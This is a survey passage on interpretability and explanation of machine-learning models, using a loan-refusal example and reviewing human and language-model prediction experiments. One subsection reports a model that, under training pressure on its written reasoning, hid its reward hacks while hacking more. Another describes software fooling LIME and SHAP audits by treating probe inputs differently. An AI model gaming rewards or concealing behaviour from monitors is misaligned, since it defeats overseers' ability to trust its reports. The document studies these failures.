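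*Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) judges an explanation by its interpretability, which is how well people can understand its description of the system, and its completeness, which is how accurately it describes what the system does. It requires "explainable" models to have both, so every explainable model is interpretable but not the reverse. *Definitions, methods, and applications in interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) defines interpretable machine learning as extracting relevant knowledge from a model, and includes "explainable" machine learning under the same definition. Rudin contrasts interpretable models, which people can use directly, with explanations, which are separate models built to imitate a black box.

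The table applies each vocabulary to the refused applicant.

| Source | Interpretation, or what is interpretable | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Montavon and colleagues | a typical refused applicant, described by income and missed payments | the two inputs and their scores |
| Palacio and colleagues | reading −1/3 as "missed payments count against this applicant" | inventing the cases and fitting the surrogate |
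| Erasmus and colleagues | replacing the lender's calculation with the surrogate | the lender's calculation, and also the surrogate's |
| Gilpin and colleagues | a quality of the surrogate: how easy it is to understand | the surrogate |
| Murdoch and colleagues | what the outsider learns from the surrogate | no separate meaning |
| Rudin | the lender's formula, if the lender publishes it | the surrogate |

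One author may use "explanation" for what another calls "interpretation", so the meaning of "the explanation is interpretable" depends on whose definitions it uses. For Montavon and colleagues, explaining requires a domain that people can make sense of, whereas Erasmus and colleagues hold that there must be an explanation before there is anything to interpret.

### Clear but unfaithful

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects what the model did. A clear explanation can still be unfaithful. The surrogate's formula is as easy to read as the lender's, but it overstates the effect of a missed payment, and the applicant can't tell this from the formula alone.

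Gilpin and colleagues say that a more complete explanation lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations, so their test of accuracy is close to the prediction definition. A perfectly complete explanation of a neural network would reveal every parameter and operation. But ResNet, an image classifier, has about 50 million parameters and performs about 10 billion operations on each image, so an explanation people can understand has to leave some of them out.

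They therefore suggest judging a method at several levels of detail. For instance, the outsider could drop income and fit a surrogate using only missed payments. This version gets eight of the nine cases right but wrongly approves the applicant who earns 25,000 and has missed one payment. The version with both inputs gets all nine right but makes mistakes elsewhere, and the lender's own formula makes none. Moving between these versions lets an applicant choose how much detail to take on.

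People who see only the simplest description may trust it too much. Gilpin and colleagues repeat a warning that researchers who rely on human judgements, which are biased towards simplicity, may build persuasive systems instead of transparent ones. They consider it unethical to use a simplified description to increase trust if users cannot understand its limitations, and worse to design the description to hide something undesirable.

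Murdoch and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error that a single accuracy figure can hide. Predictive accuracy measures how well the model represents the data, and descriptive accuracy measures how well an interpretation captures what the model learned. The surrogate's figure of 20,000 instead of 15,000 is a descriptive error. If the lender's formula were bad at identifying people who will repay, that would be a predictive error, and even a perfect description of the formula would reproduce it. Murdoch and colleagues also require an interpretation to be relevant to its audience. The applicant may not care about an error of 5,000, but a regulator who wants to know how the lender treats people on low incomes probably would.

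People can also produce unfaithful accounts deliberately. Palacio and colleagues report that researchers have easily fooled LIME and SHAP, another popular feature attribution method. Suppose the lender secretly refused everyone from the north district. An outsider using LIME submits invented applicants to the lender's software, and many of these might be unusual enough for the software to detect. The software could apply the formula based on income and missed payments to the invented applicants and the postcode rule to real ones. The surrogate would then show only income and missed payments, and it could match every answer the outsider received.

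### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin opposes using black boxes for high-stakes decisions and explaining them afterwards. Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to comprehend or if its owner keeps it secret. Rudin argues that any explanation of such a model must be wrong somewhere, because a completely faithful one would equal the model, and nobody would then need the model. A surrogate that agrees with the model in 90 percent of cases is wrong in the other 10 percent, and a person who cannot tell which cases these are cannot trust the surrogate for any particular case.

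Even a surrogate that matches all of a model's outputs may not explain them, because it can reach the same outputs from different inputs, as in Rudin's account of the dispute about COMPAS and race. Rudin proposes that researchers call surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. This would help a refused loan applicant, who would be more likely to ask whether a "trend" in the lender's decisions applies to their case than whether an "explanation" does.

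Rudin also objects that an accurate explanation may leave out too much. A saliency map marks the parts of an image that influenced a network. Rudin shows maps for a photograph of a dog in which the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the evidence for "transverse flute". These maps don't explain why the network chose one label (the "fact", in Miller's terms) over the other (the "foil"). Researchers often publish only the map for the correct label, which hides the problem.

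The alternative is to build an interpretable model in the first place. Rudin does not think one definition can cover every field, but says that an interpretable model usually has a restricted form. For example, its designers may allow it only a few inputs, or require its score to rise with income. For data made up of meaningful features, Rudin disputes the common assumption among researchers that such restrictions reduce accuracy. She cites a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1 percent on a fixed data set. The team improved performance much more by interpreting the results, correcting the data and trying again.

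In criminal justice, Rudin compares COMPAS with a three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes. The two predict rearrest about equally well, but a defendant could check the three-rule model in a minute. COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information, which people enter by hand. If 1 percent of entries are wrong and the errors are independent, about 73 percent of defendants will have at least one error in their record.

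*Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges* (2021) restates the policy that Rudin draws from this, which is that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. The paper predicts that people would rarely if ever use black boxes for such decisions under this rule.

### Replies to Rudin

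A partial explanation can be completely faithful within its limits, so Rudin's claim that every explanation must be wrong seems too strong. Erasmus and colleagues describe a network that outputs the absolute value of a number, turning both −3 and 3 into 3. For positive numbers, "the output equals the input" is simpler than the full rule and exactly right. Similarly, "with one fewer missed payment, the lender would have approved this loan" is a true statement about part of the lender's model. Rudin's argument does hold for a surrogate that stands in for the whole model.

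However, people need to know those limits. The words "for positive numbers" show where the simple rule applies. LIME's surrogate is valid only near the original applicant, and its weights don't show how near. Our surrogate was already wrong about someone who earned 2,000 less and had missed one payment instead of two.

In a related reply about accuracy, Murdoch and colleagues recommend simple models where these predict well enough, but say that complex data such as images may require a black box, and that post-hoc methods help most in those cases. Rudin thinks researchers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, but her firmest claims are about tables of meaningful features. The disagreement is therefore fairly small for loans and bail, and larger for a language model such as Kimi K3, for which nobody has offered a three-rule alternative.

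Erasmus and colleagues defend complex models more generally, particularly in medicine. They fear that if an explanation has to suit every clinician, patient and member of the public, only simple and possibly weaker systems will qualify. They would rather keep the stronger system and interpret its explanations for each audience, but they accept that this can be difficult. One method is to train a decision tree to imitate a neural network. A large enough tree can match the network as closely as required, but trees that imitate useful networks tend to be very large, and shrinking them makes them less accurate. This concession supports Rudin, since a tree that was both accurate and small could replace the network.

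The rule requiring proof that no equally accurate interpretable model exists is harder to defend than the preference for interpretable models behind it. A hospital can show that it tried many interpretable models and that none was as accurate, but it can hardly prove that none exists. Requiring hospitals to search seriously and publish the results would keep most of the benefit, and they could meet that requirement.

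### When an explanation is informative

Part of this dispute has a mathematical answer. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) ask whether an explanation of one output reveals anything about a model that the output alone does not. They assume the explanation is given honestly and computed exactly, so any failure comes from the method itself.

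Let F be the set of functions that the recipient thinks the model might be, f the actual model and x₀ the applicant. The recipient first sees the output, and then the explanation. Each step narrows the possibilities:

F_predict = the functions in F that give the same output as f for x₀

F_explain = the functions in F_predict that are also consistent with the explanation

The explanation is non-trivial if F_explain is smaller than F_predict, meaning it rules out at least one function that the output left open. Günther and colleagues consider this too easy to satisfy. A decision tree's output is flat except where it jumps, so its slope at almost any point is zero. Reporting a slope of zero at x₀ rules out trees that jump exactly there, but gives the recipient no useful information about other applicants.

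They therefore require more of an informative explanation. Imagine drawing a sample S of other applicants at random and listing every combination of outputs that the remaining functions could give them. The explanation is informative if, for some size of sample, there is a positive probability that it shortens this list:

Pr(F_explain on S is strictly smaller than F_predict on S) > 0

An earlier version of the paper instead measured how well the remaining functions could fit random labels. The new definition is easier to satisfy, because it includes every explanation that was informative by the earlier measure and some that were not. This makes the negative results stronger.

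Suppose the lender tells our applicant the score, 1, and how steeply it changes with each input, +2 for income and −3 for missed payments. If the applicant already knows that the score is a weighted sum plus a constant, they can work out the whole formula. The weights are 2 and −3, and the constant is 1 − 7 + 6 = 0. But if the applicant knows only that the score is some smooth function, they can't work out anyone else's score. Whatever scores we choose for a finite list of other applicants, some smooth function produces all of them and still has slopes of 2 and −3 at this one point.

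Günther and colleagues prove similar results for other methods. SHAP scores an input by how much it adds to the output, averaged over combinations of the other inputs. An anchor is a rule, such as "income below 40,000 and at least two missed payments", together with the share of cases covered by the rule that get the same output. A counterfactual explanation gives a similar case with a different output.

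| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the recipient knows that |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | any differentiable function | slopes are limited and cannot change too fast |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | the tree has a maximum depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | a decision tree of any depth | the tree has a maximum depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | – | the model is a tree of any depth |
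| Some counterfactual | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | the tree has a maximum depth |
| The nearest counterfactual | – | the model is a tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

When one explanation is uninformative, any finite number of explanations of the same kind is also uninformative. For anchors, this holds as long as the rules don't overlap.

The difference between the last two rows matters to our applicant. "With one missed payment you would have been approved" describes a single case. Suppose the lender also guarantees that no approved case is nearer, counting one missed payment and 10,000 of income as equal distances. The applicant can then work out that, with two missed payments, they would also be refused at any income between 25,000 and 45,000. Programs that search for counterfactuals usually can't give this guarantee.

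Günther and colleagues call the plain counterfactual uninformative because they measure information by what an explanation implies about a random sample of other cases, and such a sample will almost never include the exact case in the counterfactual. The counterfactual still tells the applicant a cause of the refusal and something to do about it, so an explanation can help someone meet Miller's definition for one decision and yet be uninformative in this sense. But Günther and colleagues point out that people usually act on an explanation in slightly different circumstances. By the time the applicant has cleared a missed payment, their income may have changed by a few hundred, and without some guarantee that the model's output doesn't change abruptly between similar cases, the counterfactual no longer applies.

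The result partly supports Rudin. Günther and colleagues conjecture that only simple models can have useful local explanations for every input, and they have proved one version of this. However, a neural network with millions of weights could be simple in their sense if its slopes change slowly. Explanations of its outputs would then be informative even though nobody could read the network. A lender that insists on a complex model could therefore publish a guarantee about how fast its score can change, along with each explanation, though Rudin would presumably still question the need for a complex model.

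The proofs apply to tables of data, not to text or language models. They also cover only what a recipient can rule out with certainty, though a sensible person might consider a highly irregular lending formula very unlikely. Günther and colleagues leave reasoning about likelihood for later work, and they accept that uninformative explanations can still be useful for exploring data or finding bugs. They consider informativeness necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation, since the applicant might not be able to understand an informative one.

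### Data, model and account

A person can understand an explanation without understanding the model, or the reverse, so it helps to say which of them a definition of interpretability covers. One definition in the table by Palacio and colleagues concerns only how easy the explanation is to understand and reason about. The *GFGE* framework covers both models and explanations of them.

The lender example illustrates the combinations. When the lender hid the names of its inputs, the model was clear but the data were not. If it replaces the formula with a large neural network that uses income and missed payments, only the data are clear. If it then gives applicants a surrogate for the network, they have a clear account of an unclear model. The lender could truthfully call this last system interpretable because of the surrogate, but an applicant might take this to mean that someone could check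 how the network worked.

### A model's account of itself

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives people an account in ordinary words without a surrogate. This account can become less faithful while remaining easy to read. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives an example. Google studied a training run that put pressure directly on a model's written reasoning, and measured how often the model mentioned its reward hacks, which are ways of earning a high score in training without doing the task as intended.

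During training, words connected with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggested hacking became 26 percent more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

If the 26 percent rise reflects the number of hacks, then every 100 hacks at the beginning became 126 by the end. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen from about 89 to 80. Someone who judged the model by how often it wrote about hacking would have wrongly concluded that it was hacking less.

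The run was small and did not contribute to any model that Google released. But in a comparable Google run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Google treats this as evidence that the direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions.

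## Experiments on whether people can predict models, 2018 to 2026

In the 2016 pilot study, a handful of people sorted pictures of animals, and nobody had to predict what a trained model would do. Researchers have since run much larger experiments in which people predict a model's output. People can often predict a small model if they have it in front of them, but few explanation methods have clearly helped them predict more complicated ones. Since 2023, researchers have also tested whether a language model's explanations of its own answers help anyone predict its other answers. In these experiments, the predictor is often another language model instead of a person.

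### Forward and counterfactual prediction

Most of these experiments test forward prediction or counterfactual prediction, versions of the two simulation tasks proposed by Doshi-Velez and Kim. In forward prediction, participants guess a model's output for a given input, as in the original proposal. For the counterfactual task, Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed asking participants for a change to the input that would alter the output. Hase and Bansal, in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, instead gave participants the change and asked them to predict the new output, because this is easier to do at scale. Later studies of language models do the same.

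Counterfactual prediction comes closer than forward prediction to testing whether someone knows the cause of a decision, since even the neighbour with the postcode rule could do well at forward prediction on typical applicants. It is a better test when people have to think of a change that would alter the output, because they must then find a cause. If they only have to judge a given change, they can guess, and will be right half the time if there are two possible outputs. If the change affects several features at once, a correct answer also doesn't show that the person knows which of them mattered.

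### Working through a model by hand

In the most direct test, people are given the whole model and run it themselves. Friedler, Dutta Roy and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of 930 who passed a simple addition check and said they had done their best. Each participant saw a decision tree, a logistic regression and a very small neural network. A logistic regression adds up weighted inputs, as the lender's model does, and converts the total into a probability.

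Participants followed the tree as a flow chart and worked through the other two models on step-by-step arithmetic worksheets. They then saw a slightly different input, along with their earlier working, and had to give the new output. The researchers chose the inputs so that participants who guessed, or who assumed that the output stayed the same, would have a 50% chance of being right on each question.

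| Model | Correct on the original input | Correct after the change | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

With the neural network, participants did better than chance on the original input, but their 54 percent accuracy after the change could easily be due to guessing. Many could follow the network's worksheet but couldn't say what a small change to the input would do, even with the worksheet in front of them. Anyone who can simulate a model in Lipton's sense can in principle redo the calculations with a changed input, but perhaps these participants didn't want to do all the arithmetic twice.

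The inputs had names like "a" and "b", so participants could not use knowledge of the subject to guess the output. This made the comparison between models fairer, but participants could simulate the models without knowing what the numbers stood for. The results also depend on the worksheets, and a better display might have helped participants simulate the neural network.

Friedler and colleagues also counted the operations needed to run each model on a given input. In one of their trees, an input that went through five questions needed 17 operations, and one that went through ten needed 32. As the count rose, people took longer and made more mistakes. The count depends on the input as well as the model, which fits Lipton's suggestion that a large tree can still be easy to follow for a single prediction.

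### What slows people down

The prediction definition requires people to predict efficiently as well as correctly, and some experiments have concentrated on time. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, who included Been Kim, used people's speed to choose between models. They first trained many models that were all accurate enough, then timed machine learning researchers as they worked out the models' outputs. A model's score on an input was

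score = longest time allowed − average time taken

An algorithm used the scores so far to choose the next model to test. Designers usually choose simple models by a measure that a computer can calculate, such as the number of nodes in a tree or the average length of its paths. The models that people answered questions about fastest tended to be simple by different measures on different data sets, so no single measure could replace timing people's answers.

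Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, studied which kinds of complexity take people the most time. They used decision sets (collections of if-then rules) about the food preferences and medical treatment of imaginary aliens. Participants could not already know what an alien should eat, so they had to use the rules. Depending on the question, they said what the system would recommend, whether a given recommendation was right, or whether its correctness would change if one fact about the alien were different.

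New concepts slowed people down the most. For example, a lender could define a "reliable payer" as someone with at most one missed payment, then use that phrase in its other rules. Each new concept added about six seconds to the time people took to answer correctly, while each additional rule added about one second. The paper's text and table disagree about whether the effect of additional rules was statistically significant for the medical rules or the food rules. Repeating the same terms in several rules had no clear effect.

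People were between 8 and 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a condition each time than when the rules gave it a name. The researchers had expected names to save time, because readers could look up the definition once instead of reading the full condition in every rule. A designer who shortens a model by inventing new terms may therefore make it harder to use.

None of these kinds of complexity clearly affected accuracy, probably because participants knew accuracy was their main goal and took more time when they needed it. Of the 900 people recruited, 367 remained in the analysis. Most of the others had failed the practice questions, so the results describe people who were already fairly good at following logical rules.

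People took longer to answer questions about changes than questions about the system's recommendation, and they answered fewer of them correctly. But the same kinds of complexity slowed people down on both, so Lage and colleagues suggest that researchers could save money by asking only the simpler questions about recommendations. Those questions may miss differences between models, however. On the original inputs, people did not do significantly worse with the neural network in the earlier table than with logistic regression, and the difference became clear only when they had to predict the effect of a change.

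### Learning about a model from explanations

Nobody can work through a large model by hand, so other experiments test whether explanations help people predict the output of a model whose workings they can't see. Hase and Bansal criticised earlier experiments of this kind because some showed participants an explanation of the same output they had to predict, which could give the answer away. A LIME explanation, for example, includes the model's predicted probability. None of the earlier experiments had compared examples shown with explanations to the same examples shown without them.

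The participants were 32 students who had taken at least one computer science or statistics course. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples of a model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated their predictions for the same new cases. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the model's output for an edited input, first without and then with an explanation of its original output.

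The researchers also made sure the models were wrong in half the cases. Otherwise, a student could have scored well by working out the true answer, without knowing anything about the model.

The study tested LIME, anchors, prototypes, a method that shows the steps from an input to a similar one with a different output, and a combination of all four. The 2,166 responses showed only two clear improvements. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by about 11 percentage points, and prototypes raised it in the counterfactual test by about 10. Both estimates have a margin of error of about 9 points. The paper reports 20 such comparisons, and one would be expected to look significant by chance, so even these two results are not very secure.

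One of the failures shows that an explanation can be correct and still not help with a counterfactual question. The model had judged a review beginning "A bittersweet film" to be positive, and the anchor was the single word "bittersweet", meaning that the model usually judges similar reviews positive if they contain that word. The edited review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed other words too, and students had to predict whether the result would change. The anchor didn't help them because it covers only reviews that contain "bittersweet", so it gives no information about whether a positive result depends on the word.

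In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues objected that Hase and Bansal's students always made their first predictions without explanations, so any improvement could come partly from practice. Practice alone can't have helped much, though, since most of the methods produced no clear improvement. Colin and Fel's team instead assigned a separate group to each condition, with 1,150 participants in total. Participants studied a model's outputs on some images, with or without heatmaps showing which parts had influenced it, and then predicted its outputs on new images without heatmaps. Another group saw heatmaps that marked eye-catching parts of the image but contained no information about the model.

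In the first of three tasks, the model was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but relied on the background. People who had studied its outputs without heatmaps predicted about 62 percent of new outputs correctly, compared with 82 percent for people who had seen heatmaps from a method called Grad-CAM. The uninformative heatmaps didn't help. In the second task, classifying leaves, all six heatmap methods helped a little.

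The third task used photographs from ImageNet, half of which the model had misclassified, and none of the heatmap methods helped. Grad-CAM, the best method for the huskies and wolves, had the lowest score of the six. A heatmap shows which parts of an image the model relies on, which is most of what someone needs to know if the model is relying on snow in the background. It is less useful if the model relies on the right object and still misclassifies it.

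The researchers also tested whether standard measures of faithfulness predicted which heatmaps would help people, and none did. These measures remove the parts of an image that a heatmap marks as important and record how far the model's score falls. A heatmap can do well on them by marking the pixels that affected the output, even if people still can't tell what about those pixels mattered.

### Predicting a language model from its own explanations

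A language model can explain its answers in ordinary sentences, and people may try to apply those explanations to other questions. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) formalizes this. A person sees an input x, the model's output and its explanation, and forms a mental model h. For a new input x′, h(x′) is the output the person expects, or ⊥ if the person can't tell. A good explanation should be general, so that people can predict the model's output for inputs the explanation doesn't mention, and precise, so that those predictions are correct. If the lender told the refused applicant that one fewer missed payment would have led to approval, the explanation would be precise but not very general. "We refuse people with poor payment records" is more general, but would often lead applicants to expect the wrong result.

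Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested this with people. Their 28 volunteers saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then guessed how GPT-4 would answer a related question. They guessed first without GPT-4's explanation of its original answer, and then with it. The instructions told them to predict the model's answer even if they thought it was wrong.

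Accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, or about 15 more correct answers out of 700. With so few people, this could easily be due to chance, and practice might also explain it. The type of related question mattered much more than the explanation. When the second question replaced a word like "all" with "some", people were right 82 percent of the time without an explanation. When it reversed an assumption behind the first question, they were right only 36 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. A researcher could therefore make GPT-4 look easy or hard to predict by choosing different questions.

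Participants also wrote down their reasons. The explanations seemed to help when they contained a rule that also applied to the second question. In one case, GPT-4 had compared postal workers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as an example of a plausible detail that led someone away from a correct answer.

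### Language models as predictors

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so many researchers use language models as the predictors instead. In *INTERPRETO*, Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025) describe a library for explaining language models that includes an automated prediction test. They treat being able to simulate a model's behaviour as understanding it.

In Hong and Roth's study, explanations helped language models far more than they helped people. The weaker of two models gained about 30 percentage points on average and the stronger one about 15, compared with 2 for people. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the language models were given more questions, as well as explanations by two other models. The language models also seem to have been able to decline to guess, so some of their gain may have come from answering more often. On the questions that people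 had answered too, the language model's guesses matched theirs only about 60 percent of the time, while random guesses would match 50 percent of the time. A language model's score is therefore poor evidence of what a person could predict.

It can still be evidence of how much information an explanation contains. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases. In one task, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its judgement of a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

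gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if accuracy rises from 70 to 80 percent, the gain is 10 of a possible 30 points, or about 33 percent. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11 to 37 percent. No explanation could have produced a gain of 100 percent, because the models sometimes gave different answers to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, the highest possible gain was 78 percent and the actual gain was 36 percent.

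Between 5 and 15 percent of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. One of these explanations was for a decision about a car that could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and gave a principle of not taking active measures as its reason. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so that principle can't have determined its first decision.

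These tests are about changes, but they don't always separate causes from correlations. Mayne and colleagues took each pair of cases from real data, because invented changes can produce impossible patients, and let the two cases differ in up to two features. Suppose we tested the neighbour this way with our applicant, who lives in the north and has two missed payments, and a real applicant with the same income who lives in the south and has one. The lender would refuse the first and approve the second, and the postcode rule would predict both decisions correctly. Only an artificial pair that differs in just one of the two features would show that the rule is wrong.

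### Information about the model or about the question

An explanation can also improve predictions by revealing something about the question instead of the model. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), three small language models answered questions about short passages, and a fourth predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. Reasoning that the models wrote before answering raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points, while explanations they wrote after answering raised it by only 3 to 4. Telling the predictor which sentence had most influenced the answer raised it by 10 to 17 points, but highlighting single words had almost no effect. Rewriting the highlighted evidence more fluently didn't help much either.

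The researchers then showed the predictor one model's reasoning and asked it to predict a different model's answers. Reasoning by Llama-3-8B improved predictions of that model's own answers by 24 points and predictions of the other models' answers by about 18, so roughly three quarters of the benefit did not depend on which model had written the reasoning. In one case, the second question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning included the fact that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine. The predictor used this information about the passage, rather than about the model, to correctly expect no answer.

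Mayne and colleagues made a similar comparison by replacing each explanation with one from a different company's model that had given the same answer. Models' own explanations produced gains of 30 to 36 percent, and the replacements produced gains of 28 to 33 percent. The models' own explanations were better in all five families of models, so the researchers conclude that models have some special knowledge of themselves. But the advantage was only 2 to 4 percentage points, so explanations from a model with no access to the other model's workings still produced about nine tenths of the gain.

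The explanations may still have been right about the causes. Models trained on similar data may reach the same answer for the same reasons, and an explanation by one would then be true of the other. But a high score can show that an explanation came from a model's knowledge of itself only if other models' explanations score clearly lower.

### Testing one change at a time

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) designed a test that depends more directly on causes. Their system looks for unexpected behaviour in a language model's responses, edits the prompt, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. For example, one short program had a function, randomNum(max, min), that multiplied a random number by "max" and added "min". Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for the function's output in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a"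 and "b", without changing what the program did, the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30, which showed that the original names had caused most of the errors.

The researchers turned results like this into claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it changed it by 15 or less. They also tried to filter out edits that altered several things at once. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then judged how likely each claim was to be true.

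They used this test to evaluate three interpretability tools that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. One tool answers questions about the activations, another describes them in sentences, and the third breaks them into labelled features. All three had helped in earlier experiments, where researchers trained a model to have a hidden quirk and others had to find it. But here, Claude predicted the effect of an edit no better with any of the tools than from the conversation alone. The result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors.

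The tools' outputs usually included both the feature that the edit changed and the resulting behaviour, but not that one caused the other. Only 0.6 percent of the true claims from the tool that writes sentences stated a causal link. The predictor therefore had to guess at causes from things that appeared together. The tools could read activations but not alter them, because the researchers had decided that a predictor that could intervene would be running the experiment instead of predicting its result.

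They also trained models to explain their own behaviour, using explanations their system had produced. The new explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. This fits Hong and Roth's first study, where the stronger predictor gained about half as much as the weaker one. A capable predictor can already work out much of what an explanation contains, so it benefits less from the explanation and its accuracy may suffer more when the explanation is wrong.

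Training models only to say whether an edit would change their answer worked better, and the trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8. But when Karvonen and colleagues trained a second model on the same data about the first, it predicted the first model equally well, so they found no sign of the special self-knowledge that Mayne and colleagues reported. They made this comparison with only two small models, and with yes-or-no predictions instead of written explanations, so the two results may not conflict. Either way, any advantage a model has in explaining itself seems small.

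### Confidence and noticing mistakes

Several of these studies also asked people how well they thought they understood, and their answers sometimes matched their performance. In the alien experiments, people rated questions as harder when the questions took them longer to answer. But Lage and colleagues warn that this may be because online workers earn more per hour when they work faster, and so dislike questions that take longer.

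Ratings of explanations have been less reliable. Hase and Bansal asked students to rate from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". Higher ratings did not clearly go with more correct predictions. A combination of four methods was among the highest rated, although it did not clearly help students predict the system. In a later experiment, GPT-4's explanations raised people's average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5 but their accuracy by only 2 percentage points, so judging the explanations by users' confidence would greatly overstate how much they helped.

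*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) compared more abilities than the other studies. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model used either two features or eight, and people saw either its formula or only its predictions. The two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same predictions for every apartment in the experiment, so any difference in people's answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

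For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict and said how confident they were. They then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model overestimated their prices. People who noticed the mistake could correct it by giving a lower estimate.

As the researchers expected, people predicted the model best when they saw the formula with two features. But they didn't follow the model's predictions any more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate. People who saw a formula were also worse at correcting the model's mistakes than people who saw only its predictions.

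Seeing the formula did not always help people predict the model either. When the researchers reanalyzed their first two experiments, people who saw the formula with eight features predicted the model worse than every other group, including people who saw no formula. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than their main results.

They suspected that the formula gave people too much to look at. In the third experiment, people estimated the price themselves before they saw the model, and those who saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than those who saw it in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some people saw a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual, and for them seeing the formula was almost no disadvantage. People needed to look at the apartment as well as the model to notice the model's mistakes, and testing whether they can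 predict the model doesn't check whether they look at the apartment.

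## What it takes to understand a model, 2019 to 2026

Miller's definition depends on the word "understand", which Miller does not define. Since 2019, several philosophers have applied older work on understanding to machine learning. They disagree about whether people can understand a model through an account that is partly false, whether a model can be too complex to explain, and whether interpretability is worth pursuing.

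### Why three points?

Suppose a loan officer knows the lender's formula by heart but doesn't know why each missed payment takes 3 points off the score. If someone asks why the model refused the applicant with an income of 35,000 and two missed payments, the officer can go through the calculation, name both causes and work out what the model would decide in any other case. In that sense the officer understands the decision completely, but can't say whether 3 is a sensible number, or whether it would still be sensible in a recession, when many reliable people miss payments.

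In *ML interpretability*, Räz (2024) distinguishes understanding a model from using it to understand something in the world. The officer understands the model but can't use it to understand borrowers. Rudin likewise uses "explanation" for an account of how a model works, not how the world works. Räz also distinguishes understanding a finished model from understanding how training produced it. "Why 3?" could therefore be about the lender's data and training, or about why people who miss payments fail to repay loans. Training is arguably a cause of the refusal, since it set the weight. But an applicant could know everything that led to the refusal, including the training, without knowing whether the lender is right about borrowers.

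Philosophers also distinguish understanding why something happened from understanding a whole subject or system, which they call objectual understanding. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that understanding why something happened is objectual understanding on a smaller scale. Páez describes someone who has often heard that greenhouse gases are warming the earth but knows nothing else about it. This person knows why the earth is warming, but Páez thinks they don't understand why, because they couldn't say what would happen if all human activity stopped or if a volcano erupted on the scale of Krakatoa in 1883.

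By this standard, an applicant who learns only that the missed payments caused the refusal knows the cause without understanding it. Miller's definition allows degrees of understanding, so we could also say the applicant understands the cause a little. Either way, Páez's argument implies that the applicant has to learn something about the model as a whole to understand one decision better.

### Ability and feeling

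Páez judges understanding by what a person can do, such as answering questions about what would have happened under different conditions. The philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks propose a different ability. They think a theory is intelligible to scientists who can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculations. Räz uses both abilities to judge whether someone has grasped a model.

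A person can simulate a model in Lipton's sense without having the overall grasp that de Regt and Dieks have in mind. For example, a clerk might work through the lender's formula for every applicant without making a mistake, but never notice that nobody who earns less than 20,000 gets a loan. The clerk would still pass any prediction test that allowed time for the arithmetic.

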